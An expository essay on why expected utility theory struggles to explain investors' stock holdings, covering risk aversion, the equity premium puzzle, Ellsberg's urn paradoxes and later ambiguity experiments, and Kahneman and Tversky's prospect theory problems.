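# Ellsberg's paradox and prospect theory as rivals to expected utility in investing

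## What expected utility tells an investor to do

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of how people choose when they do not know what will happen. In the theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Economists use the theory to predict choices and to give advice, and much of the theory of investing rests on it. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that reasonable people do not always act on probabilities. Starting in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses instead of wealth and distort probabilities even when they know them. Both criticisms apply to how much of their savings people put into stocks, a question to which expected utility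 gives unusually definite answers.

### Utility and risk aversion

*The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders* (Mankiw and Zeldes, 1991) describes a gamble in which a fair coin toss determines whether someone can spend $50,000 or $100,000. Most people would rather have the average, $75,000, for certain. Economists call this preference risk aversion. Expected utility theory accounts for it by assuming that each extra dollar of spending adds less utility than the one before.

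Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of spending. The two outcomes then have utilities of 10.82 and 11.51, and their average is 11.17, which is the logarithm of $70,711. So this person finds the coin toss as good as a sure $70,711. She would give up to $4,289 of her average spending to avoid the risk.

Other people may be more or less cautious than that. The usual measure of caution is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, A. The value of an extra dollar to someone who spends c is proportional to c^(−A), so a higher A means that value falls faster as spending rises. With logarithmic utility, A = 1, and doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to her. With A = 3, doubling her spending cuts that value to an eighth, and the sure sum she would value as much as the coin toss drops to $63,246.

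### Known probabilities

The rule of averaging utilities needs a justification, since a cautious person might also want to consider the worst case. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on how a person ranks lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities. Her ranking must be complete and consistent, and small enough changes in probability must not reverse a preference. The most important condition is the independence axiom. If she prefers lottery L to lottery M, she must also prefer a given chance of L to the same chance of M, when the remaining probability leads to the same outcome in both cases. For example, an investor who prefers one fund to another should still prefer it if an order for either fund has a one-in-ten chance of failing and leaving her in cash.

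The averaging follows from a substitution. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An outcome in between has a utility equal to the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the person would find just as good. On a scale from $50,000 to $100,000, the logarithmic investor gives $70,711 a utility of one half. Under independence, she likes a lottery just as much after each outcome is replaced by its equivalent chance of the best one. The lottery then has only the best and worst outcomes, and its total chance of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. That sum is expected utility, so anyone who prefers a higher chance of the best outcome ranks lotteries by it.

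### Unknown probabilities

Unlike a coin toss, a stock does not come with known probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" only for uncertainty that a person can measure with numerical probabilities, as opposed to uncertainty that she cannot measure. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg lists the situations in which Knight thought numbers did not apply: the person does not know the relevant frequencies, cannot calculate them from first principles, or faces a unique event or a momentous decision that she will take only once. Since Ellsberg, the usual word for uncertainty about outcomes with unknown or doubtful probabilities has been "ambiguity".

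Investors have plenty of data but still face some uncertainty about average returns. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, found that US stocks returned 6.18 percentage points a year more than short-term debt between 1889 and 1978, with a standard error of 1.76. Even with ninety years of returns, the true average difference could therefore be anywhere from roughly 2.7 to 9.7 points, assuming the next ninety years resemble the last.

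The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational person can treat all uncertainty as risk. He built on the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 had proposed measuring a person's belief by the bets she would make on it. Someone who gives an event a probability of one third, for example, would bet on it at odds of two to one. If she can bet on either of two events for the same prize, her choice shows which one she thinks is more likely.

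This works only if her bets are consistent in the sense defined by Savage's axioms. Four bets on a central bank's next interest rate decision can illustrate this.

| Bet | Bank raises | Bank cuts | Bank holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added to both if the bank holds. Savage's sure-thing principle says that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both pay the same. III and IV pay the same if the bank holds, and otherwise they pay what I and II pay, so an investor who takes I over II must also take III over IV. Savage thought people accepted this principle more readily than any other principle of decision outside logic, except perhaps consistent ranking. Ellsberg notes that when the probabilities are known, the principle amounts to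 a form of the independence axiom.

Savage proved that anyone who obeys this principle and a few others acts as if she assigned one probability to each event and maximised expected utility with those probabilities. One of the other principles is that the size of the prize must not affect which event she bets on. This theory is called subjective expected utility. Someone who follows it evaluates a stock whose odds she has guessed in the same way as a coin whose odds she knows. It takes several choices to tell whether someone behaves this way. Ellsberg points out that a person who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails might think them equally likely, or might consider only the worst outcome of each bet, which is the same for both.

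### One stock and one safe asset

Now let an investor put a fraction w of her wealth into a stock fund and the rest into a safe asset. Write R for the stock's return in excess of the safe one, μ for the average of R and σ² for its variance. Suppose that μ is 5% a year and the standard deviation is 20%, so that σ² = 0.2² = 0.04. If her utility is logarithmic and, to keep things simple, the safe asset returns nothing, she wants the w that makes the average of ln(1 + wR) as large as possible. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so this average is about

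wμ − w²σ²/2.

The first term is the reward for holding the stock and the second is the cost of its risk. Their difference is largest where μ = wσ², which gives

w = μ/σ² = 0.05/0.04 = 1.25.

She should borrow a quarter of her wealth and hold stock worth 1.25 times her wealth. This is a decent approximation. If the stock either gains 25% or loses 15%, with equal chances, its return has the same mean and variance, and the exact answer is 1.33 times her wealth.

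For an investor with risk aversion A, the formula becomes w = μ/(Aσ²). She puts 62.5% of her wealth into the stock if A = 2, 12.5% if A = 10, and about 4% if A = 30. Her age does not appear in the formula. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) cites 1969 proofs by Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson that if returns follow a random walk and A is constant, the right share of stocks is the same for every horizon. An investor who wants mostly stocks at 35 should then still want them at 64. Benartzi and Thaler add that most investors find this very counterintuitive.

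Even the most timid investor in these examples holds some stock, because the reward term grows in proportion to w and the cost term in proportion to w². With logarithmic utility, a position of 100% of wealth brings a reward of 5% against a risk cost of 2%. At 10% of wealth the reward is 0.5% and the cost 0.02%, and at 1% of wealth the reward is 250 times the cost. Economists call risk "second-order" for small positions. For a very risk-averse investor the cost is 30 times as large, but the reward still exceeds it if her position is small enough.

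The argument does not depend on the approximation. An investor who owns no stock has the same wealth whether the market rises or falls, so an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. She is therefore effectively risk-neutral about her first dollar of stock, and only the sign of the premium μ matters. She should buy a little stock if μ is positive and sell a little short if it is negative. Nonparticipation, meaning no position in either direction, is right only when μ is exactly zero.

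This conclusion could fail for three reasons. The investor's wages might rise and fall with the stock market, so that she carries some stock-market risk before she buys any stocks. Owning any stocks might involve a fixed cost or take a fixed amount of attention. Or her utility might have a kink at her present wealth, so that small losses hurt disproportionately. The standard theory rules out such a kink by assuming that utility functions are smooth.

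### What households and markets do instead

**More than two in five US families own no stocks, even after decades in which holding them became easier.** Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports from the Federal Reserve's latest survey that 56% of families owned stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, and 19% owned shares directly. The overall figure was 58% in 2022, then the highest on record according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023).

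Fixed costs explain part of this. On the figures used above, an investor with A = 5 would put a quarter of her wealth into stocks, and being able to do so would be worth a sure gain of about 0.6% of her wealth a year. That is $625 for someone with $100,000 but only about $6 for someone with $1,000, which is too little to justify an afternoon of paperwork. In the 1984 survey that Mankiw and Zeldes used, 72.4% of families owned no stock, and 43% of those had less than $1,000 in other liquid assets. Ownership also rose with income and education, as one would expect if the effort of learning about stocks deters some people. But among families with more than $100,000 in other liquid assets, only 47.7% owned any stock. The survey had just 86 such families, so the percentage is rough, but it is hard to see what fixed cost would keep around half of them out.

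Many people who pick their own stocks diversify badly because they hold only a few. Suppose a single company's stock has the same expected excess return as the market, 5%, but a standard deviation of 40% instead of 20%. An investor with logarithmic utility who can buy only that stock should put 31% of her wealth in it, compared with 125% in the market, and she gets a quarter of the benefit. The stock's extra risk brings no extra expected return, and she could remove it at little cost by buying a diversified fund instead.

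**Investors favour companies close to them.** They put far more into domestic companies than those companies' share of the world market would suggest, and some employees put a good part of their retirement savings into their employer's shares. The second habit is harder to square with expected utility, because a worker's wages already depend on her employer, so she should want less of its stock than a stranger would.

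**Stocks have returned far more than safe assets.** Over the years that Mehra and Prescott studied, the average real return was 6.98% on stocks and 0.80% on short-term debt, an equity premium of 6.18 percentage points. In *The Equity Premium*, Mehra (2003) extended the US data to 2000 and found a premium of 6.9 points. He also listed postwar premiums for four other countries, ranging from 3.3 points in Japan to 6.6 in Germany. After inflation, a dollar invested in US stocks in 1926 had grown to about $266 by 2000, while a dollar in Treasury bills had grown to $1.71.

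### Why the equity premium is a puzzle

Stocks are riskier than bills, so expected utility predicts some premium, and the dispute is over its size. Under the portfolio formula alone, the premium does not look too large. With a premium of 6.2% and a standard deviation of 16.7%, an investor with A of about 2.2, an ordinary degree of caution, would hold all her wealth in stocks. But the formula assumes that her spending swings as much as her portfolio does, and in the data spending is much smoother.

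Under expected utility, an asset should be risky if it does badly when people are already cutting back on consumption. The premium on stocks should therefore equal A, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, times the covariance between stocks' excess return and consumption growth. Mankiw and Zeldes calculated this covariance from Mehra and Prescott's data. The standard deviation was 3.6% for consumption growth and 16.7% for the excess return on stocks, and the correlation between them was 0.40. The product of these three numbers is about 0.0024, so a premium of 0.062 requires A to be about 26.

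Mehra and Prescott worked in the other direction, from plausible values of the risk-aversion coefficient A to the premium. They built a model economy in which a single representative household consumes all output and a share of stock is a claim on that output. They matched the average, variability and persistence of consumption growth to the US record. Earlier studies, on subjects including farmers' choices and business cycles, had mostly put A between about zero and two, so Mehra and Prescott allowed values up to 10. The largest premium the model could produce, with a safe interest rate between zero and 4%, was 0.35 percentage points.

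Later writers usually state the finding as a required value of A. Benartzi and Thaler credit Mehra and Prescott with an estimate "in excess of 30", but the 1985 paper contains no such estimate, and the number depends considerably on the method. Mankiw and Zeldes's estimate of 26 falls to 17.5 when corrected for the use of annual averages, and rises to 89 if based only on data from 1948 to 1988, when consumption varied less. A simplified version of the model in Mehra requires a value of about 48. The exact figure of 30 is therefore unreliable, but all of these values are far outside the range that economists had thought reasonable.

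The coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000 shows what they would mean:

| Relative risk aversion (A) | Sure sum as good as the coin toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 |
| 3 | $63,246 |
| 5 | $58,566 |
| 10 | $53,991 |
| 20 | $51,858 |
| 30 | $51,209 |

Someone with A = 30 would accept a certain $51,209 in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. She gives up a 50% chance of an extra $48,791 to avoid a 50% chance of ending up with $1,209 less. An extra dollar when she has $100,000 is worth about a billionth as much to her as an extra dollar when she has $50,000, so the possibility of getting $100,000 barely affects her choice.

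Even if people dislike risk more than they seem to, a high A creates a problem with interest rates. In the standard model, A measures both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending over time. Consumption per head grew by nearly 2% a year, so households with a high A would want to borrow to spend more now, and interest rates would have to be high to stop them. Mehra calculates that A = 10 would imply a safe real rate of 12.7%, when the actual rate was about 1%.

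Some of these facts count more against the theory than others. Fixed costs can explain why poor households stay out of the market, and wages that move with stocks could explain why some others do. Ellsberg, like Kahneman and Tversky, challenges the theory's premises. He denies that a person's bets always reveal a single set of probabilities, and argues that people knowingly break the sure-thing principle when the odds are unknown. An investor without a single probability distribution has no single μ to put into the formula, so the argument that she should always hold a little stock doesn't apply to her. Kahneman and Tversky's challenge applies even when the odds are known. They argue that people value gains and losses from a reference point, not final wealth, and don't weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. If losses weigh more than gains, utility has a kink at the reference point,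 and the risk of even a small holding is no longer second-order.

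## Ellsberg's urn problems and the experiments that followed

Ellsberg devised two sets of bets and argued that many reasonable people would break Savage's axioms when choosing among them, and would stand by their choices. Both sets involve a random draw from an urn of coloured balls, and the bets differ in how much the person knows about the urn's contents.

### Two urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn I has an unknown number of red balls, anywhere from 0 to 100, and Urn II has 50 of each colour. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn has that colour, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg first asked people, for each urn, whether they would rather bet on red or on black. He then asked which urn they would choose for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black.

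Most people, Ellsberg reports, did not care about the colour but chose Urn II for both bets. These choices fit no set of probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that red has a probability p in Urn I. Her expected utility from betting on red there is

p·u($100) + (1 − p)·u($0).

For Urn II the formula is the same with ½ in place of p. Since she prefers $100 to nothing, she should choose Urn II for red only if p is less than ½. The probability of black in Urn I is 1 − p, so she should choose Urn II for black only if 1 − p is less than ½, which means p is more than ½. No value of p satisfies both conditions. A minority chose Urn I for both bets, and the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that no value of p fits their choices either.

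Risk aversion doesn't explain Ellsberg's paradox. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so cautious and bold people alike should take the bet with the better chance of winning.

Knight had imagined the same comparison in 1921. He thought that a man who did not know the mix would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely, but most of Ellsberg's respondents did not bet that way. Many still preferred to bet on red from Urn II when it held 49 red balls and 51 black. After seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from Urn I, or two of each, people would pay somewhat more for a bet on that urn, but still much less than for one on Urn II.

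### Three colours in one urn

The second problem directly tests the sure-thing principle. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The bets have the same form as the four bets on the central bank.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
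| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often chose I over II and IV over III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, choosing I over II requires r > b. Choosing IV over III requires b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r. Again, no probabilities satisfy both conditions, and the proof does not depend on a third of the balls being red. Fewer people chose II and III, which no probabilities can satisfy either, because the same inequalities are reversed.

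These choices are fairly easy to understand. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while bet II's chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. When yellow also pays $100, bet IV has exactly a two-thirds chance, while bet III's could be anything from one third to one. Under Savage's principle, the bettor should ignore the yellow column because it is the same for both bets in each pair, but that column determines which bet has known odds.

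### Whom Ellsberg asked

Ellsberg put hypothetical choices to colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". According to Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, most were faculty members at seminars Ellsberg gave at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and the RAND Corporation, the research institute where he worked. The 1961 article gives no counts, so "most people" is Ellsberg's impression of his audiences.

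Ellsberg worked this way because he wanted people to learn that their choices broke Savage's axioms and to have time to change their minds. Savage had offered the axioms as advice that a sensible person would want to follow. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson and the statistician Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms, or said that they would. Jacob Marschak, another economist, and Norman Dalkey of RAND broke them cheerfully. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them, felt guilty and went back to think again.

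Savage was among those who broke the axioms and, on reflection, wanted to keep their choices. Ellsberg first showed him the examples in February 1958, and wrote in 1961 that he had been reluctant to test him again. Savage had earlier broken his own axioms in a problem with known probabilities, posed by the French economist Maurice Allais, but that time he decided he had made an error and reversed his choice.

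This is weak evidence about how people generally behave. It is better evidence against the view that nobody who understood Savage's axioms would knowingly reject them, because a few clear cases are enough to challenge that view.

Other researchers were finding similar behaviour at the time. John Chipman, who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis, ran a real experiment in 1957 with boxes of broken matches. Subjects knew the proportions of heads and stems in some boxes but could only inspect a sample of ten from each of the others. They chose a box and won 25 cents if they drew a head. Ellsberg called the set-up almost identical to his two urns and thought the results strongly supported him. The two men disagreed on how much ambiguity matters. Chipman held that it only breaks ties between bets that otherwise look equally good, whereas Ellsberg's respondents would accept slightly worse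 odds to avoid it.

At first, the profession mostly held that people who broke the axioms needed to learn the theory better. Zappia dates the first experiment prompted by Ellsberg's article to 1964, and interest then largely faded until the 1980s.

### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg's respondents told him that the quality of their information bothered them, and that their choices did not come from the size of the prizes or from which colours they thought likely. Ellsberg called this quality of information ambiguity, and thought it depended on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information and on whether it all agrees. Someone with plenty of data can still face high ambiguity if the data conflict or seem irrelevant. His examples from outside the laboratory were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar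 opponent.

A person in this position may have a best estimate of the probabilities while thinking that several other estimates are nearly as reasonable. Adapting an idea of the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, Ellsberg proposed that she scores each act x as

ρ·est(x) + (1 − ρ)·min(x)

and takes the act with the highest score. Here est(x) is the act's expected utility on her best estimate, min(x) is its lowest expected utility on any estimate she finds reasonable, and ρ is her confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. When ρ = 1, the rule is just expected utility. When ρ = 0, only the worst reasonable expectation counts, as in the later maxmin model.

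The worst expectation differs from the worst payoff. All four bets on the three-colour urn can pay nothing, so a person who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent between them.

To apply the rule to that urn, let $100 have a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0. Her best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely, but she thinks black could have any probability from zero to two thirds. Bet II, on black, then has an expected utility of 2 on her best estimate and 0 at worst. If her confidence ρ is ¼, the bet scores ¼·2 + ¾·0 = 0.5. Bet III, which wins unless the ball is black, has an expected utility of 4 on her best estimate and 2 at worst, so it scores ¼·4 + ¾·2 = 2.5. The other two bets have known odds, so their scores don't depend on ρ.

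| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Score if ρ = ¼ | Score if ρ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II: black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| III: red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| IV: black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

(In the table that Ellsberg printed, black and yellow have changed places, which makes no difference to the scores.)

For any ρ the scores are 2, 2ρ, 2 + 2ρ and 4, so she prefers I to II and IV to III whenever ρ is below 1. Both preferences weaken as her confidence grows. This would explain why people in the two-urn problem became more willing to bet on Urn I after seeing a few balls from it.

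The rule also explains why her bets reveal no probabilities. With ρ = ¼, she treats black as if it had a 1/12 chance when she bets on it and a 7/12 chance when she bets against it. Ellsberg called this conservatism, not pessimism. She doesn't expect the worst mix of balls, but she gives it extra weight because she doesn't trust her estimate. William Fellner, an economist at Yale, published a rival explanation in the same issue of the journal. His subjects preferred to bet on a deck of cards whose composition he guaranteed, and he suggested that they replaced their true probabilities with "slanted" ones. Ellsberg objected that the slant in Fellner's account did not depend on the payoffs, and he doubted that the account could explain all of the choices.

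Ellsberg argued that the rule will tend to favour familiar courses of action over innovations, sometimes even when the familiar course is very risky, because people usually think they know the odds of what they already do. He added that they may be deceiving themselves. An investor who keeps her savings in her employer's shares could be an example, if familiarity with the company makes her feel she knows the odds.

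### How common ambiguity aversion is

Many experimenters have since repeated the urn problems under controlled conditions, mostly with real payments. Across about 40 experiments with the classic urns, on average slightly more than half of subjects were ambiguity averse. So Ellsberg was right that the behaviour is common, but a large minority didn't mind ambiguity or sought it.

The figure depends on how experimenters pay people. They usually ask each subject for several decisions and then pay for one of them, chosen at random. Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that randomising can remove ambiguity. If a coin toss decides which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. With 80 red balls out of 100, for instance, it is ½·0.8 + ½·0.2 = 0.5. Choosing at random which decision to pay for may remove the ambiguity in the same way.

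*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) tested this on 434 people in five groups. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and a second held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag was giving up money to avoid ambiguity. People in one group picked a colour and made a single decision. Those in the other four groups made a decision for each colour, and a die determined which one counted. In these four groups, choosing the unknown bag both times gave an even chance of €10.20 whatever chips it held, which is strictly better than an even chance of €10.

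About 50% of the subjects who made a single decision chose the known bag. In the other groups, between 25% and 29% chose it for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that around half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered their decisions together and used the die as a hedge. Careless choices could also explain some of the drop, since subjects in these groups had to choose the known bag twice to count as averse. But if the conclusion is right, many earlier experiments have underestimated ambiguity aversion.

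A subject facing a single decision could always hedge by tossing a coin in her head to pick the colour, but few people seem to do this. In a follow-up, the experimenters prepared the unknown bag only after subjects had decided. Some theories imply that this would make a mental coin toss useless, yet the subjects chose much as before.

### Unlikely events and losses

Ellsberg's classic urns offer gains with chances between one third and two thirds, and people's attitudes to ambiguity look different for losses and for other likelihoods. In *Ambiguity attitudes*, a survey of the experiments, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) report that people are commonly averse to ambiguity when gains are moderately or very likely and when losses are unlikely, but often seek it when gains are unlikely or losses are more likely. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*,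 tested over 500 people in a single framework and found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains, but not in general once they introduced losses or lower likelihoods. Experimenters find ambiguity seeking less reliably, and comparisons across countries show less aversion for losses than for gains but little actual seeking.

Consider an urn with balls of ten colours, where a bet on one colour has a 10% chance on the best estimate. Ellsberg's 1961 rule implies that people avoid this bet if they don't know the mix, because the worst case (no balls of that colour) can only lower its score. In his doctoral thesis of 1962 he allowed for some optimism by replacing the worst expectation with a mix of the best and the worst:

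ρ·est(x) + (1 − ρ)·[α·max(x) + (1 − α)·min(x)].

Let ρ be ¾ and α be 0.4, let winning have a utility of 1, and let the person consider every mix reasonable. The bet on one colour then scores 0.175, better than a known 10% chance. A bet on nine of the ten colours scores 0.775, worse than a known 90% chance. An even bet scores 0.475. The same person therefore seeks ambiguity for unlikely gains and avoids it for likely ones. Her best estimates range over 80 points, from 10% to 90%, but her scores range over only 60. This compression is called ambiguity-insensitivity because she does not distinguish enough between likelihoods when the probabilities are unknown.

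Choices about losses are harder to explain with this rule. When the chances are even and every mix is considered reasonable, a person avoids ambiguous gains only if α is below ½ and seeks ambiguous losses only if α is above ½. Anyone who does both must have a different α for gains than for losses, so her choices depend on what counts as a loss, which Ellsberg's theory does not define.

### Comparing bets

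The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky suspected in 1995 that much of the aversion to the unknown urn comes from seeing both urns at once, because the known urn reminds people of what they don't know about the other. They asked people to value the two kinds of bet. Halevy (2007) reports in *Ellsberg Revisited* that the values did not differ significantly when people were not comparing the bets. Halevy suggests another explanation for this result, which is that people may find it hard to price any bet by itself. If so, the isolated prices are partly arbitrary and could hide a real preference.

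How strongly people avoid ambiguity in an experiment probably depends on what other options they are offered. An investor compares options when choosing between a savings account and a stock fund, or when looking at a domestic and a foreign fund side by side. Someone who considers only one fund may hardly notice the ambiguity.

### Halevy's four urns

An urn with an unknown mix of balls can be thought of as a compound lottery, which is a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. The first lottery determines the mix of balls, and the second determines which ball is drawn. Expected utility requires people to multiply out the probabilities and treat the result like any other risk. If people dislike compound lotteries even when they know every probability, missing information may not fully explain Ellsberg's results.

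Halevy tested this with four urns of ten balls, all red or black. The first held five of each colour, and the second had an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 determined the number of red balls. For the fourth, the ticket was either 0 or 10, so all the balls were the same colour. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each urn, so that the experimenter could not rig the mix against them. A winning bet paid 2 Canadian dollars in the first round, which had 104 subjects, and 20 dollars in the second, which had 38.

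Each subject then named the lowest price at which she would sell each bet. A computer drew a random offer, and she sold at that offer if it was above her price and played the bet otherwise. She did best to name her true minimum, since a higher price could make her miss a good offer and a lower one could make her sell for too little. Halevy paid subjects for all four urns, which avoids the problem with paying for only one randomly chosen decision.

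| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Any number from 0 to 10 red, equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The first, third and fourth urns all give an even chance of winning, yet subjects priced the compound lotteries below the simple one. In the first round, the discount was 18 cents for the unknown urn and 11 to 13 cents for the two compound lotteries. So known but complicated odds lowered prices more than half as much as unknown odds did.

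The link was even closer for individuals. Of the 142 subjects in the two rounds, 23 gave the same price to the three urns with known odds, and 22 of those also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the 119 who gave the known urns different prices, only six were neutral towards ambiguity. Much of this link comes from 17 people who priced every bet at its expected value and might have picked a round number, but the link remains statistically significant without them.

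The people who did not multiply out the probabilities split into two groups of nearly equal size. One group's prices tended to either fall or rise as more of the uncertainty moved to the first stage. The other group valued the first and fourth urns about equally but priced the third differently, usually lower. No theory of ambiguity that Halevy considered fits both groups.

Later experiments found a weaker connection between ambiguity aversion and difficulty with compound probabilities. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to multiply out compound probabilities. Almost a quarter of those who did multiply them out still cared about ambiguity, and all of them were in the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016)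 describes an experiment with students and policy makers in which most people handled known compound probabilities correctly if the problem was simple enough. Difficulty with compound probabilities therefore probably explains part of many people's ambiguity aversion, but it can't explain all of it.

### From urns to investments

Urn experiments can separate ambiguity from the other reasons someone might avoid a bet. The prizes are identical and the person has no reason to favour one colour, so the bets differ only in what she knows about them. Stock markets don't allow this comparison, because nobody can see what an investor believes about returns. The urn experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that every investor acts on a single probability distribution.

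The urn experiments are much less informative about how many stocks an investor will hold. What subjects are told about an urn limits what it could contain, but investors must decide for themselves which average returns are reasonable. If an investor accepted the range of 2.7 to 9.7 percentage points that ninety years of US data suggest for the equity premium, even her worst case would favour stocks. For Ellsberg's rule to keep her out of the market, she would have to distrust the historical record enough to think that the premium might be zero or negative.

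Stocks also involve both gains and losses, and both likely and rare events. The laboratory pattern suggests that an investor might dislike ambiguity about a crash, which is an unlikely loss, but be attracted to ambiguity about a small company that could multiply in value.

Investors can also watch returns come in, whereas most urn experiments involve a single draw. In *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, Ert and Trautmann let people sample outcomes from the ambiguous option before choosing, and the usual pattern of preferences reversed. What people learned about the odds explained only part of the change. Ambiguity might therefore matter more to someone who has never owned stocks than to someone who has followed them for years, although watching a few draws in a laboratory is much simpler than learning about a market whose returns may change over time.

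Researchers have since brought Ellsberg's problems closer to investing. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, turned the three-colour problem into a portfolio choice by analysing how people divide money between one asset with a known chance of paying and two with unknown chances. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* reports a survey that replaced urns with real assets: a familiar company's stock, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. Investors averse to ambiguity about one of these assets tended to be averse to it about the others.

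## Kahneman and Tversky's choice problems and prospect theory

Ellsberg's respondents broke the sure-thing principle when they did not know the odds. Allais had shown in 1953 that people also break it when they know the odds exactly. Savage himself broke it when he answered Allais's problem, which can be stated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
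|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But C and D are just A and B with $1 million taken away from tickets 12 to 100. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing A over B requires

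u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m),

which means that 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m). Choosing D over C requires the opposite. In Ellsberg's problems no probabilities fit people's choices. In Allais's problem the probabilities are given, and no utilities fit, however cautious the person is.

### The 1979 problems

For *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave many problems of this kind to students and university faculty. The choices were hypothetical and the amounts were in Israeli pounds. The median family's net income was then about 3,000 pounds a month.

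Kahneman and Tversky began with a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. Allais's effect therefore does not depend on unimaginably large prizes.

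They also asked people to choose between pairs of simpler options, first as gains and then as losses of the same size.

| Option A | Option B | People | Chose A for gains | Chose A for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 95 | 20% | 92% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 95 | 65% | 42% |
| 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 66 | 14% | 92% |
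| 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 66 | 73% | 30% |

Under the independence axiom, dividing the chances of winning two gambles by the same number should not change which one a person prefers. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a chance of winning 4,000 or a sure gain of 3,000, 20% of people chose the gamble. When they divided both chances by four, 65% chose the 4,000 option. They called the extra appeal of a sure gain the certainty effect. Preferences also reversed without a sure gain when they cut the chances of winning 6,000 and 3,000 from 45% and 90% to fractions of a percent.

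Turning the gains into losses reversed the majority choice in every pair, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. This rules out a general preference for certainty, since 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. When the probabilities were very small, most people took risks for gains and avoided them for losses. Of 72 people, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, and 83% preferred losing 5 for sure to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The first choice resembles buying a lottery ticket, and the second buying insurance.

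People also ignored features that the options had in common, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect. They told 141 people about a game in two stages, with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Anyone who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but had to choose between these before the game began. The choice was therefore between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 overall. 78% chose the 3,000, although most people had preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 when they saw the overall chances.

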